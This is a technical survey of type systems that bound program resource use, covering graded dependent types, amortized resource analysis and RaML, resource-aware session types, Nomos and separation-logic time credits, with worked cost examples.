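In a language with dependent types, types can mention values. For example, the type Tokens 6 could describe permission for six more calls. This raises the question of whether mentioning a value in a type counts as using it. If it did, a linear value could hardly appear in any type, because the mention would be its one permitted use and the program could not use it again.

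In 2016 Conor McBride proposed counting any use of a variable in a type as zero uses. *Graded Modal Dependent Type Theory* (Moon, Eades and Orchard, 2020) illustrates this with the function that takes a type a and a value x of type a, and returns x. Here x has grade 1 and a has grade 0, so the compiler can erase a from the running program. Moon and colleagues count uses in types separately, because McBride's approach cannot express that a type does not mention a variable at all.

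When a program calls a function, the argument replaces the parameter, so a soundness proof must show that this substitution preserves typing. McBride's system put grades on results, with grade q meaning "produce q copies of this". Abel, Danielsson and Eriksson explain in *A graded modal dependent type theory with erasure, formalized* (2026) that substitution fails in this system when q is ω. Robert Atkey's 2018 revision of the system, called quantitative type theory, fixed this by allowing only 0 and 1 on results, where 1 marks values that exist at run time and 0 marks those needed only for type checking.

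Idris 2 is a programming language based on this theory. As Edwin Brady explains in *Idris 2* (2021), the theory allows any semiring, but the language fixes the grades 0, 1 and ω. A programmer can still limit calls to six by putting the number in a type instead of a grade. The paid call would then have a type along these lines:

call : Tokens (n + 1) ⊸ Query → Answer ⊗ Tokens n

Each call consumes a linear token value and returns one whose number is smaller by one. A program that starts with Tokens 6 cannot make a seventh call, because it then holds Tokens 0, and 0 is not n + 1 for any n. The number n appears only in types, so it has grade 0 and uses no memory or computation at run time. As with budgets, the limit holds only if trusted code alone can create tokens.

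Abel and colleagues checked their proofs with the proof assistant Agda, a sensible precaution after the error in McBride's system. Their theory covers a family of grade systems. They prove that substitution works and that grades remain valid as a program runs. For suitable grades, they also prove that erasing the parts of a program with grade 0 does not change the number it computes.

Recursion was harder because addition and multiplication alone do not determine the grade of a function that repeats a step n times. Abel and colleagues therefore require an additional operation on grades. The operation in their 2023 version made linearity hard to express, and they have since replaced it with a more flexible one.

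### Inputs and effects

The grades so far count how often a program uses its inputs. A grade can also describe an effect, meaning what happens when a computation runs. For example, the type T₅ Answer could stand for a computation that spends at most $5 and produces an answer. Running a computation of type T₃ A and then one of type T₄ B gives a combined computation of type T₇ B. Such types are called graded monads, and Katsumata and others worked out their general form in 2014. Sequencing them requires only one operation on grades, which in this example is addition.

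Effect grades suit spending better than the input rule, which multiplies an argument's cost by the number of times the function uses it. Suppose the argument is a $5 search. Most languages run the search once, before the function starts, so it costs $5 however often the function uses the answer. An effect grade always gives $5, but the input rule gives $15 if the function uses the answer three times and $0 if the function never uses it. The input rule does match the small languages that Liepelt and colleagues study, because these recompute an argument each time a function uses it.

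Input grades are still necessary when one function receives another. Each run of the helper above makes two calls, so if a call costs $5, helper has the type Query → T₁₀ Answer. The type checker can conclude that main(helper) costs at most $30 only if main's input grade records that it uses its argument three times. Input grades also suit limits on a particular thing, such as a voucher that a program may redeem only four times. In 2016 Gaboardi and colleagues combined both kinds of grade in one system, and Granule supports both.

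### Counts that depend on data

The function map applies a function f to every element of a list. Hughes and colleagues give f the grade [0..∞] in Granule because an ordinary list type doesn't specify the list's length. If f makes a paid call, this grade doesn't limit the number of calls. If the type included the length n, the grade of f could be n, and a list of 12 messages would lead to 12 calls.

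Dal Lago and Gaboardi develop this idea in a type system called dℓPCF. Their example is a function that doubles a number by recursion:

double(x) = 0 if x = 0, and 2 + double(x − 1) otherwise

An ordinary type says only that double takes a number and returns a number. In dℓPCF, its type is

[b < a + 1] · Nat[a] ⊸ Nat[2 × a]

Nat[a] is the type of the number a, so the result is exactly twice the input. The prefix [b < a + 1] means that the function uses its argument a + 1 times, and b numbers these uses from 0 to a. With an input of 3, the function calls itself on 2, 1 and 0, and each of the four calls checks whether its number is zero. The abstract machine behind the system recomputes each smaller number from the original input, so it uses the 3 four times.

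The same language of sizes can describe more complicated patterns. If round i of a loop makes i calls, for i from 0 to n − 1, the total is the sum 0 + 1 + … + (n − 1), which is 45 for n = 10. Recursive calls can also branch. If a planning function calls itself on three subtasks, and each of those calls makes two more, the function runs 1 + 3 + 6 = 10 times. dℓPCF has a special expression for the size of such a tree of calls.

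The soundness theorem turns these counts into a limit on running time. If the checker derives a weight K for a program t that computes a number, the program finishes within (K + 1) · |t| steps of the abstract machine, where |t| is the program's size. For example, a program of size 20 with weight 9 takes at most 200 steps.

Dal Lago and Gaboardi also prove a converse, which is rare for a type system. If a program in PCF, a small functional language with unrestricted recursion, produces the number n in m steps, then dℓPCF has a derivation that gives exactly n as the result and a weight of at most m.

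To use those rules, however, a checker must prove inequalities between sizes, such as that the total number of calls is at most n² for every n. Completeness requires a language of sizes that can express every total computable function, and access to every true inequality between those sizes. *Linear Dependent Types in a Call-by-Value Scenario (Long Version)* (2012), which extends the approach to languages that evaluate arguments before calling a function, points out that by Gödel's incompleteness theorem no formal proof system can derive all of these inequalities. Completeness therefore holds only relative to an oracle, an imaginary device that correctly decides whether any such inequality is true.

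A working checker has no oracle, so its designer has to restrict the sizes that types can express. Dal Lago and Gaboardi made dℓPCF adjustable in this way. Simpler size functions make types easier to check but cover fewer programs. If sizes may contain only addition and multiplication by constants, a computer can decide every inequality between them. A loop that makes 3n calls then has an exact grade, but one that makes n² calls does not.

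## Automated amortized resource analysis: inferring a cost bound from a program

Automated amortized resource analysis (AARA) infers a cost bound from the text of a program. Graded types count how often a program uses each value, whereas AARA assigns units of cost, called potential, in advance to the data that the program processes. The program uses up this potential as it runs. The word "amortized" comes from an older technique in which operations that use few resources are counted as using more than they do, to cover later operations in the sequence that use many. *Potential Functions as Types* (Grodin, Chu and colleagues, 2026) credits this technique to Sleator and Tarjan's work in the 1980s.

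### A queue built from two lists

In many functional languages, a program can add or remove an element in constant time only at the front of a list. A queue adds elements at the back and removes them from the front, so programmers often build one from two lists. The program adds new elements to the front of an "in" list and removes old ones from the front of an "out" list. If the out list is empty when the program needs an element, it first moves everything across from the in list, one element at a time, which reverses the order and puts the oldest element at the front.

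Suppose each insertion, move and removal takes one step. If 50 elements are in the in list and none in the out list, the next removal takes 51 steps. A checker that assumes the worst case for every operation therefore calculates 50 × 1 + 50 × 51 = 2,600 steps for 50 insertions followed by 50 removals. But each element moves only once, so the true total is 150 steps for 50 insertions, 50 moves and 50 removals.

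The analysis reaches the true total if it assigns 2 units to each insertion. One unit covers the insertion, and the other stays with the element until it moves. A removal then needs 1 unit, because the stored units cover any moves, and the total is 50 × 2 + 50 × 1 = 150.

Hofmann, Leutgeb and colleagues (2021) explain in *Type-Based Analysis of Logarithmic Amortised Complexity* that amortized analysis gives a worst-case bound for the whole sequence, even if a single operation uses far more than its amortized share. The bound is not an average over typical runs. It is less useful when every removal must be fast, since one of them still takes 51 steps.

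The argument also fails if the program can copy the stored units. Suppose the program keeps the queue from after the 50 insertions and removes the first element from that same version 50 times. Each removal moves all 50 elements again, so the removals take 2,550 steps in total, but the stored units cover only 50 moves. Grodin and colleagues therefore treat stored units as affine.

### The potential inequality

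A potential function Φ gives the number of prepaid units for each state of a data structure. For the queue, Φ is the length of the in list. Suppose an operation turns the structure x into f(x), with true cost c(x) and amortized cost a(x). The analysis must show that

c(x) + Φ(f(x)) ≤ Φ(x) + a(x)

The units stored beforehand, together with the amortized charge, have to cover the true cost and whatever must remain in storage afterwards. For a queue with m elements in the in list, the figures are:

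| Operation | True cost | Φ before | Φ after | Amortized cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| insertion | 1 | m | m + 1 | 2 |
| removal, out list not empty | 1 | m | m | 1 |
| removal, out list empty | m + 1 | m | 0 | 1 |

The two sides of the inequality are equal in every row. For a sequence of n operations, let Φ₀ be the potential at the start and Φᵢ the potential after operation i. Adding up the n inequalities gives

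(c₁ + … + cₙ) + (Φ₁ + … + Φₙ) ≤ (Φ₀ + … + Φₙ₋₁) + (a₁ + … + aₙ)

The terms Φ₁ to Φₙ₋₁ occur on both sides and cancel, which mathematicians call telescoping. What remains is

c₁ + … + cₙ ≤ (a₁ + … + aₙ) + Φ₀ − Φₙ

Potential is never negative, so the true cost of the sequence is at most the sum of the amortized costs plus the initial potential. An empty queue has Φ₀ = 0, which gives the bound of 150. The units of potential exist only in the analysis, so the running program does not store them.

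### Types that carry potential

In AARA, the type of a value determines its potential. Let L[q](A) be the type of lists whose elements have type A and carry q units each, so that a list of n elements has potential q × n. A list of 12 messages with $8 for each message has the type L[8](Message) and a potential of 96. Two rules describe how a program stores and releases these units:

- Adding an element to a list of type L[q](A) uses up q units, which the new element then carries.
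- Taking the first element off such a list releases q units, and the rest of the list still has type L[q](A).

A function type also includes the number of units the function needs beyond those on its argument, and the number it returns with its result. For example, a function of type ⟨L[2](Message), 1⟩ → ⟨Receipt, 0⟩ needs two units per message plus one more, and returns no units. Chu, Guo and Hoffmann (2026), in *Handling Exceptions and Effects with Automatic Resource Analysis*, point out that AARA sets every amortized cost to zero, so the initial potential has to cover the program's entire cost.

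### Inferring a bound

Suppose a function sends a list of messages at $2 each and then pays a closing fee of $1:

```
send(l) = if l is empty:           pay 1
          if l is x followed by r:  pay 2, then send(r)
```

The analysis begins with a type with unknowns q and p, ⟨L[q](Message), p⟩ → ⟨Receipt, 0⟩, and works through the two cases. If the list is empty, p units are available and the function uses 1, so p ≥ 1. If the list has a first element, removing it releases q units, so q + p units are available. The function uses 2 of these and must have p left for the next call, so q + p − 2 ≥ p, or q ≥ 2.

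Both constraints are linear, so the analysis can pass them to a linear programming solver, which minimizes a quantity subject to such constraints. The solution is q = 2 and p = 1, so the potential of n messages is 2n + 1, or $101 for 50 messages.

If the owner's budget is $100, the program can count the n messages and compare 2n + 1 with 100 before it starts. It can then reject a batch of 50, for which 2n + 1 is 101, but send a batch of 49, which costs $99.

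The soundness theorem, as stated in *Typable Fragments of Polynomial Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (Pham and Hoffmann, 2021), bounds the cost of a run by the potential at the start minus the potential left at the end. A program that never finishes can still consume resources, so *Exponential Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis* (Kahn and Hoffmann, 2020) also defines costs for unfinished runs.

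The constraints can have more than one reasonable solution. Chu and colleagues describe a function that walks down two lists together and stops at the end of the shorter one. If each step uses one unit of the resource, the constraint is q₁ + q₂ ≥ 1, where q₁ and q₂ are the units assigned to each element of the first and second lists. For lists of 50 and 10 elements, setting q₁ = 1 and q₂ = 0 gives a bound of 50, while setting q₁ = 0 and q₂ = 1 gives 10. The better choice depends on the surrounding program, so the analysis keeps the inequality in the function's type and lets the solver choose new values at each call.

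A function can also pass potential to its result. Suppose a program copies a list, using one unit per element, and then calls `send` on the copy. The copy needs the type L[2](Message), so the original needs L[3](Message), with one unit per element for copying and two for sending. The bound for the whole program is 3n + 1, or 151 for 50 messages.

### Using a list twice

If a program calls send(l) twice, the two calls cannot use the same units of potential. AARA therefore treats variables as affine and adds an operation called "share", which gives the program two names for one list and divides the potential between them. If the list has type L[q](A), the new names have types L[q₁](A) and L[q₂](A), where q₁ + q₂ = q. Each call to send needs 2 units per message and 1 at the end, so the bound for n messages is 4n + 2, or 202 when n = 50. The analysis can insert the share operations itself, and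 the program can still read the list any number of times.

If a function could capture a list together with its potential, a program could call the function repeatedly and use the same units each time. The system of Chu and colleagues therefore requires captured variables to have no potential, so the units for each call must come with its argument.

### Quadratic bounds

A program that compares every pair of items in a list makes n(n − 1)/2 comparisons, which is 1,225 for 50 items. No fixed number of units per item is enough for lists of every length. Polynomial AARA therefore gives a list several annotations. With two of them, a list of type L[q₁, q₂](A) has the potential

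q₁ × n + q₂ × C(n, 2)

where C(n, 2) = n(n − 1)/2 is a binomial coefficient, the number of pairs in a set of n items.

Removing the first item from a list of 50 eliminates 49 of its 1,225 pairs and leaves 1,176. In general, C(n, 2) = (n − 1) + C(n − 1, 2). Taking the first element off a list of type L[q₁, q₂](A) therefore releases q₁ units and leaves a list of type L[q₁ + q₂, q₂](A). Grosen, Kahn and Hoffmann (2023), in *Automatic Amortized Resource Analysis with Regular Recursive Types*, call this step a shift. The new annotations are sums of the old ones, so the constraints are linear even though the bound is quadratic.

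The comparison program begins with a list of type L[0, 1](Item). Removing the first item leaves a list of type L[1, 1](Item), which the program uses twice. It compares the removed item with each remaining one, which requires L[1, 0](Item), and it calls itself recursively on the remaining list, which requires L[0, 1](Item). These requirements add up to L[1, 1](Item), so the bound is exactly C(n, 2).

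Ordinary powers of n would also lead to linear constraints, but Kahn and Hoffmann note that binomial coefficients can express more bounds when all coefficients must be non-negative. For example, n(n − 1)/2 is a single binomial coefficient, but in powers of n it is n²/2 − n/2, which has a negative coefficient. AARA permits only non-negative coefficients because they guarantee that potential never falls below zero. The user must choose the highest degree in advance so that the solver has a finite number of unknowns.

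A program that compares each of m customers with each of n offers makes m × n comparisons. An analysis that gives each list a separate polynomial cannot express this product, so it must use a looser bound such as m² + n². For 20 customers and 50 offers, that bound is 2,900, while the program makes 1,000 comparisons. Multivariate AARA, introduced in 2011, allows products of list lengths in its bounds. Pham and Hoffmann state that it also finds bounds for programs that separate polynomials cannot bound.

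### From memory bounds to Resource Aware ML

*Two decades of automatic amortized resource analysis* (Hoffmann and Jost, 2022) dates AARA to 2003, when Martin Hofmann and Steffen Jost used it to derive linear bounds on memory for programs whose functions do not take other functions as arguments. Jan Hoffmann and Martin Hofmann introduced polynomial bounds in 2010. Later versions cover functions as arguments, the expected cost of programs that make random choices, and concurrent processes that exchange messages.

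Resource Aware ML (RaML) is the main implementation. *Towards Automatic Resource Bound Analysis for OCaml* (2016) describes a version that takes its input from the standard OCaml compiler, simplifies the program without changing its resource use, and infers multivariate polynomial bounds. These bounds can depend on the sizes of user-defined data structures.

Grosen and colleagues illustrate how precise RaML can be with a program that takes a mixed list of integers and Booleans, extracts the integers and sorts them. RaML derives a bound of n² + n on the number of new list cells, where n counts only the integers. If a list of 1,000 elements contains ten integers, the bound is 110 new cells.

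RaML was less precise for trees because it treated a tree as a list of its nodes and ignored its shape. It also had no bounds for trees whose nodes can have any number of children. Grosen and colleagues solve both problems with potential functions that count how often a pattern occurs in a data structure. C(n, 2) already does this for lists by counting pairs of elements. For trees, a pattern can be a leaf, or a node with two leaves below it. The constraints remain linear for all the data types they consider.

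### Exponential and logarithmic bounds

A function that calls itself twice on a slightly shorter list can take exponential time. Kahn and Hoffmann's example checks whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given target. It calls itself twice on the rest of the list, once with the first number included in the sum and once without it. For n numbers, this takes up to 3 × 2ⁿ − 2 basic operations, or 3,070 for ten numbers.

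To bound such functions, Kahn and Hoffmann replace the binomial coefficients with Stirling numbers of the second kind, which count the ways to divide a set into a given number of non-empty groups. In the simplest case, a list of n elements has potential q × (2ⁿ − 1). Because 2ⁿ − 1 = 1 + 2 × (2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1), removing an element releases q units and leaves the rest of the list with annotation 2q, which can be split evenly between two recursive calls.

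In the example, q is 3 and the function needs 1 extra unit. Removing a number releases 3 units, so 4 are available. Two cover a subtraction and an "or", and the other two go to the recursive calls. The initial potential is 3 × (2ⁿ − 1) + 1 = 3 × 2ⁿ − 2. An exponential bound can still be practical if the list is short. For a list of length log₂ m, the function takes at most 3m − 2 operations.

The bounds for other data structures involve logarithms. A splay tree is a search tree that rearranges itself whenever a program uses it. A single operation can take time proportional to the size of the tree, but the average time per operation over a long sequence is logarithmic. Comparisons between logarithms are not linear, so Hofmann, Leutgeb and colleagues give the solver linear versions of some facts about them. With the annotations fixed, their prototype could check one case of the rearrangement,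 with an amortized cost of at most 3 × log₂ s + 1 function calls for a tree with s leaves, or 31 calls for 1,024 leaves. In *ATLAS*, Leutgeb, Moser and Zuleger later reported the first fully automated analysis of such data structures.

### Peak cost

The potential of a function's argument bounds the function's peak memory use, and the argument's potential minus the result's bounds its net use. These bounds can be imprecise when a program uses the same data twice. Kahn and Hoffmann illustrate the problem with stack frames, the memory that each function call occupies until it returns.

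In their example, a program makes two passes over a list of n elements. Each pass needs n + 2 frames and then releases them, so n + 2 frames are enough for both. However, AARA divides the list's potential between the two passes and cannot return to the original list the potential that the first pass releases. Its bound is therefore 2n + 2, which is 102 frames for 50 elements instead of 52.

The "quantum physicist's method" of Kahn and Hoffmann tracks several distributions of potential at once. A binary search goes into either the left or the right half of a tree, but ordinary AARA provides potential for both. With the new method, one distribution puts all the potential on the left half, another puts it all on the right, and the analysis uses the one that fits the branch. Each distribution also needs to cover only the net resource use of an operation, provided at least one of them has enough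 potential for the peak.

Kahn and Hoffmann tested a prototype by using it to analyze the stack use of 37 functions from OCaml's standard library for sets. The prototype found bounds for 36 of them. Thirty of these bounds were tighter than RaML's, and RaML's were never tighter.

### Exceptions and effects

An exception interrupts a computation and transfers control to a handler, which may be in a different function. A simple way to bound the cost is to add the handler's cost to the full cost of the interrupted computation. This bound is safe, but it includes work that the interruption skipped.

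Chu and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates the distance from a fixed point to each of n vectors. The point and the vectors are lists of coordinates. The program uses 1 unit of resource for each vector and up to 1 for each of the vector's coordinates. If the point has fewer coordinates than a vector, an exception occurs and the handler uses 1 more unit. For ten vectors with 20 coordinates each, adding the maximum for each part gives 10 + 200 + 10 = 220. But the exception occurs only while the vector still has an unvisited coordinate, so the unit reserved for that coordinate can cover the handler. This lowers the bound to 210.

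To find this bound, the analysis annotates the exception with its own amount of potential. Code that raises the exception must supply that much potential, and the handler may use it. The solver computes this amount along with all the other annotations.

The same approach works for effect handlers, which can also resume the interrupted computation, so units can pass in both directions. For example, a program may give lists to a handler for storage and later get them back with their potential intact. The system of Chu and colleagues allows a handler to resume a computation only once, because code resumed twice could use its remaining potential twice.

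The analysis was implemented for Standard ML, a relative of OCaml, and tested on 20 programs that use exceptions or effects. Existing methods cannot analyze 14 of these programs. The tests show that the analysis works on such programs, but not how often it would succeed on large ones.

### Potential as part of a library's interface

A program that uses the two-list queue depends only on the amortized costs, 2 for an insertion and 1 for a removal, and not on how the queue is split into an in list and an out list. Grodin and colleagues build this separation between costs and implementation into a type theory called Calf. Every type in their system has a potential function that is private to the library, and every function between such types includes a proof of the potential inequality. Other programs can therefore rely on the amortized costs without access to the potential function.

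Proofs in Calf can use any potential function, while AARA is limited to the families that its designers chose in advance, but somebody normally has to write the Calf proof. Grodin and colleagues reduce this work with a smaller language, Giralf, in which programs handle credits as affine values. Their inference algorithm translates a limited class of Calf programs into Giralf, finds the credits by linear programming and produces a proof of the resulting bound. They checked their central theorems in Agda.

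### Checking certificates instead of trusting the analyzer

An analysis tool is a large program and may contain errors. One precaution is to have it produce a certificate, evidence that a much smaller program can check. In AARA, the certificate is the completed typing derivation. Dall'Olio has developed a certificate checker for imperative programs, in which loops repeatedly change the values of variables, and proved the checker sound in the proof assistant Lean.

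For each loop, the certificate includes a condition that holds before every round, a bound W on the resources one round uses, and a ranking function. If the ranking function starts at K or less and falls by at least 1 per round, and each test of whether to continue uses t units, the loop uses at most K × (t + W) + t units. The final t covers the test that ends the loop. With K = 12, W = 8 and t = 1, the bound is 109 units.

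The checker must also confirm that one inequality follows from others, for instance that 2x + y ≥ 10 follows from x ≥ 3 and y ≥ 4. The certificate lists multipliers for this, here 2 and 1. Multiplying x ≥ 3 by 2 and adding y ≥ 4 gives 2x + y ≥ 10. Finding suitable multipliers can be hard, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare whole numbers.

If the 50 rounds of a loop use 50, 49 and so on down to 1 units of a resource, the checker can accept the sum, 1,275, as the bound instead of counting the maximum for every round, which would give 50 × 50 = 2,500. The checker can also compare the program in the certificate with an independent description of the source code, because a valid certificate for the wrong program would be useless.

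The checker accepts only bounds that are at most quadratic in a function's inputs, and it does not support recursive functions. If a program calls unanalyzed library code, the certificate can include an assumed cost for that code. The theorem then holds only if the assumption is true. Dall'Olio leaves the experimental evaluation to a companion paper.

### Writing programs to fit a bound

A bound can also guide the search for a program. *Resource-Guided Program Synthesis* (Knoth, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents ReSyn, a tool that takes a description of what a program should do and a limit on the resources it may use, then constructs a program that meets both requirements.

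For example, the user may want the elements that two sorted lists have in common. A straightforward program searches the whole second list for each element of the first. For two lists of 100 elements, RaML's bound on this program is 10,200 recursive calls. If the user allows one unit per element of each list, or 200 in total, ReSyn rejects the straightforward program because the first search uses up all the units on the second list. ReSyn must find a program that moves through both lists together.

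Even the order of two calls can affect a program's cost. Suppose joining two lists costs 1 unit for each element of the first list. A program can combine three copies of a list l by joining l and l, then attaching the result to the end of another l. This costs 2 units per element of l. If the program instead attaches the third l to the end of the result, the cost is 3 units per element, because the second join has to go through a list twice as long. For a list of 50 elements, the costs are 100 and 150 units.

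ReSyn checks the bound while building a program and abandons a partial program as soon as it exceeds the bound. In experiments by Knoth and colleagues, this was faster than generating complete programs and then analyzing them.

### Programs for which inference fails

No tool can bound every program, because the problem is undecidable, but Pham and Hoffmann prove that every function computable in polynomial time has at least one program that polynomial AARA can analyze. Their construction requires a known time bound, so it doesn't help a programmer who is looking for one. They also point out that programmers need detailed knowledge of the technique to work out why an analysis failed and how to change the program.

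AARA can also fail because it derives a program's bound from the bounds for its parts. For example, a program that applies an exponential-time function only to very short lists may run in polynomial time overall, but polynomial AARA still cannot analyze it because it cannot give that function a type.

AARA also cannot bound a loop that retries until a server answers, since the loop has no ranking function. Suppose each attempt costs $3:

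```
retry() = pay 3, then if the server answered: stop
                      otherwise:              retry()
```

If each call requires p units and uses 3, then p − 3 units remain for the next call, which also requires p. The constraint p − 3 ≥ p has no solution.

The programmer can add the missing counter by passing in a list of permitted attempts and removing one element for each attempt. The constraint becomes q ≥ 3, and five attempts cost at most $15. The programmer must then decide what happens when the list is empty. A limit of five will abandon a server that would have answered on the sixth attempt. No analysis can make this decision from the program text, because it depends on how much an answer is worth.

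### Dependence on the cost model

If a supplier changes a fixed price, the programmer can update the program and rerun the analysis. Prices that vary during a run are harder to handle. In the system of Chu and colleagues, each payment instruction has a fixed amount. A program can pay a variable amount n by going through a list of n elements and paying 1 for each, but the elements must already carry those units. If a program receives the price from a supplier during the run, none of its original input has potential set aside for that price, so the programmer has to set a maximum price and make the program reject anything higher.

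The memory and time a program uses depend on the system that runs it. Many languages use a garbage collector, which automatically frees memory the program no longer needs. Niu and Hoffmann, in *Automatic Space Bound Analysis for Funct. Progs. with GC*, note that most analyses either assume manual memory management or ignore the freeing of memory, so their bounds are inaccurate for these languages. Dall'Olio's approach to time needs a maximum duration for each instruction. On processors with caches, which store recently used data for faster access, an instruction's duration depends on what the program did before, so in general no fixed figure per instruction is correct.

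## Dividing one budget among parallel processes

The programs considered so far made one payment after another. Now suppose that three processes, meaning parts of a program that run at the same time, share a budget of $100, and each wants to make a $60 purchase. Each process reads the balance before any of them pays, and correctly finds that $100 is enough. All three then pay, spending $180 in total. If each also writes its own result, 100 − 60, back to the shared balance, the final balance is $40, with no sign of the overspending.

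This is a check-then-spend race, in which the balance goes out of date between the check and the payment. Tests can easily miss the error because, if the processes happen to run one at a time, the second reads $40 and correctly stops. Khan provoked the same race among AI sub-agents.

### Splitting the budget or locking it

One way to prevent the race is to use a lock, which only one process can hold at a time. A process must hold the lock from before it compares the price with the balance until after it subtracts the price. Rust's compiler rejects a program in which two threads change a balance without any such protection. But it accepts a program that reads the balance under a lock, releases the lock, and later reacquires it to subtract the price without comparing again, even though that program still has the race.

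The other solution is to split the budget beforehand. The linear rule for pairs allows each variable on only one side of the pair. The same rule applies to parallel processes, so two processes cannot both receive the budget b. The program has to split b and give each process a part. No process then waits for another or needs information about what the others are doing.

Splitting a budget can stop a process even when the whole budget would cover all the work. Suppose a program divides 12 units equally among processes A, B and C, which need 6, 1 and 1. Process A gets only 4 units and must stop before it finishes, although the three together need only 8. If the processes instead shared a single balance of 12 protected by a lock, all three would finish. An unequal split would also work, but only if the needs are known in advance, for instance from a static cost bound.

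Returning unused units removes most of this difficulty. After B has spent 1 unit, it can pass its other 3 to A, which then holds 7 and can spend 6. After C has spent its 1 unit, 4 of the original 12 remain. In general, if the total need does not exceed the budget and every process returns what it does not use, the returned units cover every shortfall. However, A may have to wait until B has finished.

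Locking has its own weakness when a job draws its units in many small steps. Suppose two processes each need 7 units and draw on a locked balance of 12, one unit at a time. Each may get 6 units before the balance runs out. The cap holds, but neither job is done. If one process had reserved 7 units before it started, at least that job would have finished.

### Messages that carry potential

To return units while other processes are still running, a process needs some way to send them. Session types, which Honda introduced in 1993, describe the order of messages on a channel between two processes, a provider and its client. The type of a simple counter is

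counter = &{inc : counter, val : bits}

The symbol & means the client chooses. If it sends "inc", the counter goes up by one and the channel's type is counter again. If it sends "val", the provider replies with the binary digits of the number. The channel's type changes with each message, so the checker can reject a client that sends "inc" when it should be receiving digits. Channels are linear, so each has exactly one client.

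Das, Hoffmann and Pfenning (2017), in *Work Analysis with Resource-Aware Session Types*, combine these types with amortized analysis. Processes store potential, messages carry it, and the type of the channel states how much each message carries. The accounting has three rules:

- To send a message that costs m units and carries r, and then continue with p, a process needs at least p + r + m units.
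- A process that receives a message carrying r units adds them to its own.
- To start a new process that needs p units, and then continue with q, a process needs at least p + q.

Starting a process thus splits a budget, and a message can hand units back.

Das and colleagues illustrate the rules with a counter made of one process per binary digit. Each message uses 1 unit, and an "inc" message also transfers 1 unit to its recipient. A process stores 1 unit if its digit is 1 and none if its digit is 0. Suppose the counter stands at 5, or 101 in binary, and a client with 2 units increments it. The lowest digit changes from 1 to 0 and carries to the middle digit, which changes from 0 to 1. The next table gives the units in each place.

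| Event | Client | Highest digit | Middle digit | Lowest digit | In transit | Messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| start, 101 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| client sends inc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| lowest digit receives it | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| lowest digit becomes 0 and sends inc | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| middle digit becomes 1, giving 110 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Every row adds up to 4. More generally, the soundness theorem guarantees that the potential in the whole system plus the work already done never increases, whatever order the processes run in. Potential cannot be negative, so the number of messages is at most the initial potential. Raising the counter from 7 to 8 takes four messages, but the client still supplies only 2 units because the three digits that change from 1 to 0 each already store one unit. A counter that starts at zero needs at most 2n messages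 for n increments.

Assigning units to reading the number is harder, because the work depends on how many digits there are. Das and colleagues put the value n into the type and let "val" carry 2⌈log₂(n + 1)⌉ + 2 units, which is 22 for n = 1,000. Without n in the type, every increment would have to supply units in advance for a later reading, and the same counter would hold 2,000 extra units. The 2017 system had no inference, so these annotations had to be worked out by hand. *Session Types with Arithmetic Refinements and Their Application to Work Analysis* (2020) makes sizes a formal part of the types. Before a process uses r of its q units, the checker must prove q ≥ r from the constraints on the sizes.

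The annotations also let programmers compare programs that follow the same protocol. In one queue that Das and colleagues analyze, each new element travels to the end of a chain of processes, so inserting an element into a queue of 50 takes 100 messages. In a version built from two lists, an insertion has an amortized cost of 6 messages, however long the queue is.

For upper bounds, the potential has to be affine. *Probabilistic Resource-Aware Session Types* (2020) points out that linear potential reflects a program's exact resource use, so the checker would reject a process whose branches use different amounts. If one branch uses 2 units and another uses 5, the process must start with 5 and be allowed to discard 3 if it takes the first branch.

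### Nomos

A linear channel has a single client, so it doesn't suit an auction, which has several bidders. *Resource-Aware Session Types for Digital Contracts* (Das, Balzer and colleagues, 2019) presents Nomos, a programming language that also lets several clients share a channel. Nomos is designed for writing digital contracts, which are programs that hold assets for several parties and carry out an agreement among them. These contracts usually run on a blockchain, a ledger that many machines copy and keep consistent.

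In Nomos, the lock is part of the session type. A client acquires the contract, communicates with it over a private linear channel, and releases it. The contract must have the same type when released as when acquired, so the next client can rely on the protocol. In the auction, the client provides 22 units when it acquires the contract, enough for the path through the session that uses the most. If the client cancels, the contract returns 21 units. A losing bidder who collects their money gets 7 units back.

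Money and the item for sale are linear values. The type checker would reject code that replaced a bidder's earlier bid with a new one instead of adding the two, because the earlier money would be lost. It does not check that numbers describing the money are accurate. The example wallet contains a linear list of coins and an ordinary integer that counts them, and Das and colleagues state that they trust the programmer to update the integer correctly.

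Clients can also contribute potential to work that none of them carries out alone. In one version of a voting contract, each voter stores some potential in the list of votes, and the contract uses it to count the votes after the election closes.

The programmer can write an asterisk for any unknown amount of potential, and a linear programming solver will find the value. Das and colleagues tested a prototype on eight case studies, including an auction, an escrow and a bank account. One case study, a voting contract, had two versions, which made nine programs of 30 to 176 lines. Type checking took less than 0.7 milliseconds per program, and inference took less than 10 milliseconds. Speed matters because machines on a blockchain would check code from strangers, who could submit programs designed to keep a slow checker busy. In five of the nine programs, the inferred bound equaled the actual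 resource use on every path. In the other four, the gaps came from branches that use different amounts of resources. The largest gap was 8 units, in a contract that pays a reward for solving a puzzle.

These are small programs that the language's designers wrote themselves, and the cost model charged 1 unit per operation instead of real blockchain fees. Nomos also permits deadlock. If one transaction holds the auction and waits for the bank while another holds the bank and waits for the auction, neither can continue. The cost bound is still met, but only because the deadlocked transactions perform no more operations.

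### Time credits

Session types suit processes that exchange messages. For programs that instead change data structures in shared memory, researchers use separation logic. The formula A * B means that the available memory divides into two separate parts, one satisfying A and the other B, so a program that changes only the first part cannot affect what B describes.

Atkey (2011), in *Amortised Resource Analysis with Separation Logic*, extended the formulas to cover consumable resources as well as memory. A formula can describe a list whose elements carry units, as in AARA, and a program can change the first element and spend its units without affecting the rest of the list. With stored units, Atkey's description of the two-list queue needs only the two amortized costs, whereas with a single global counter of resource use it has to mention the lengths of both lists. In a variant of the logic,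 a program can request more of a resource as it runs, but must handle a refusal.

Later work on running time calls the units time credits. In the notation of Moine, Westrick and Tassarotti (2026), in *A Separation Logic for Parallel Time Complexity with Work and Span Credits*, W(n) stands for n credits, and

W(n + m) ≡ W(n) * W(m)

A proof can therefore split W(12) into W(4) * W(8) and give one part to each of two parallel tasks, but it cannot turn W(4) into W(4) * W(4). Each step that the cost model counts uses up one credit. The logic has no rule for creating credits during a proof, so if the proof starts with W(12), every run takes at most 12 counted steps. When parallel tasks end, the proof can recombine their unused credits. Like potential, credits play no part in the running program.

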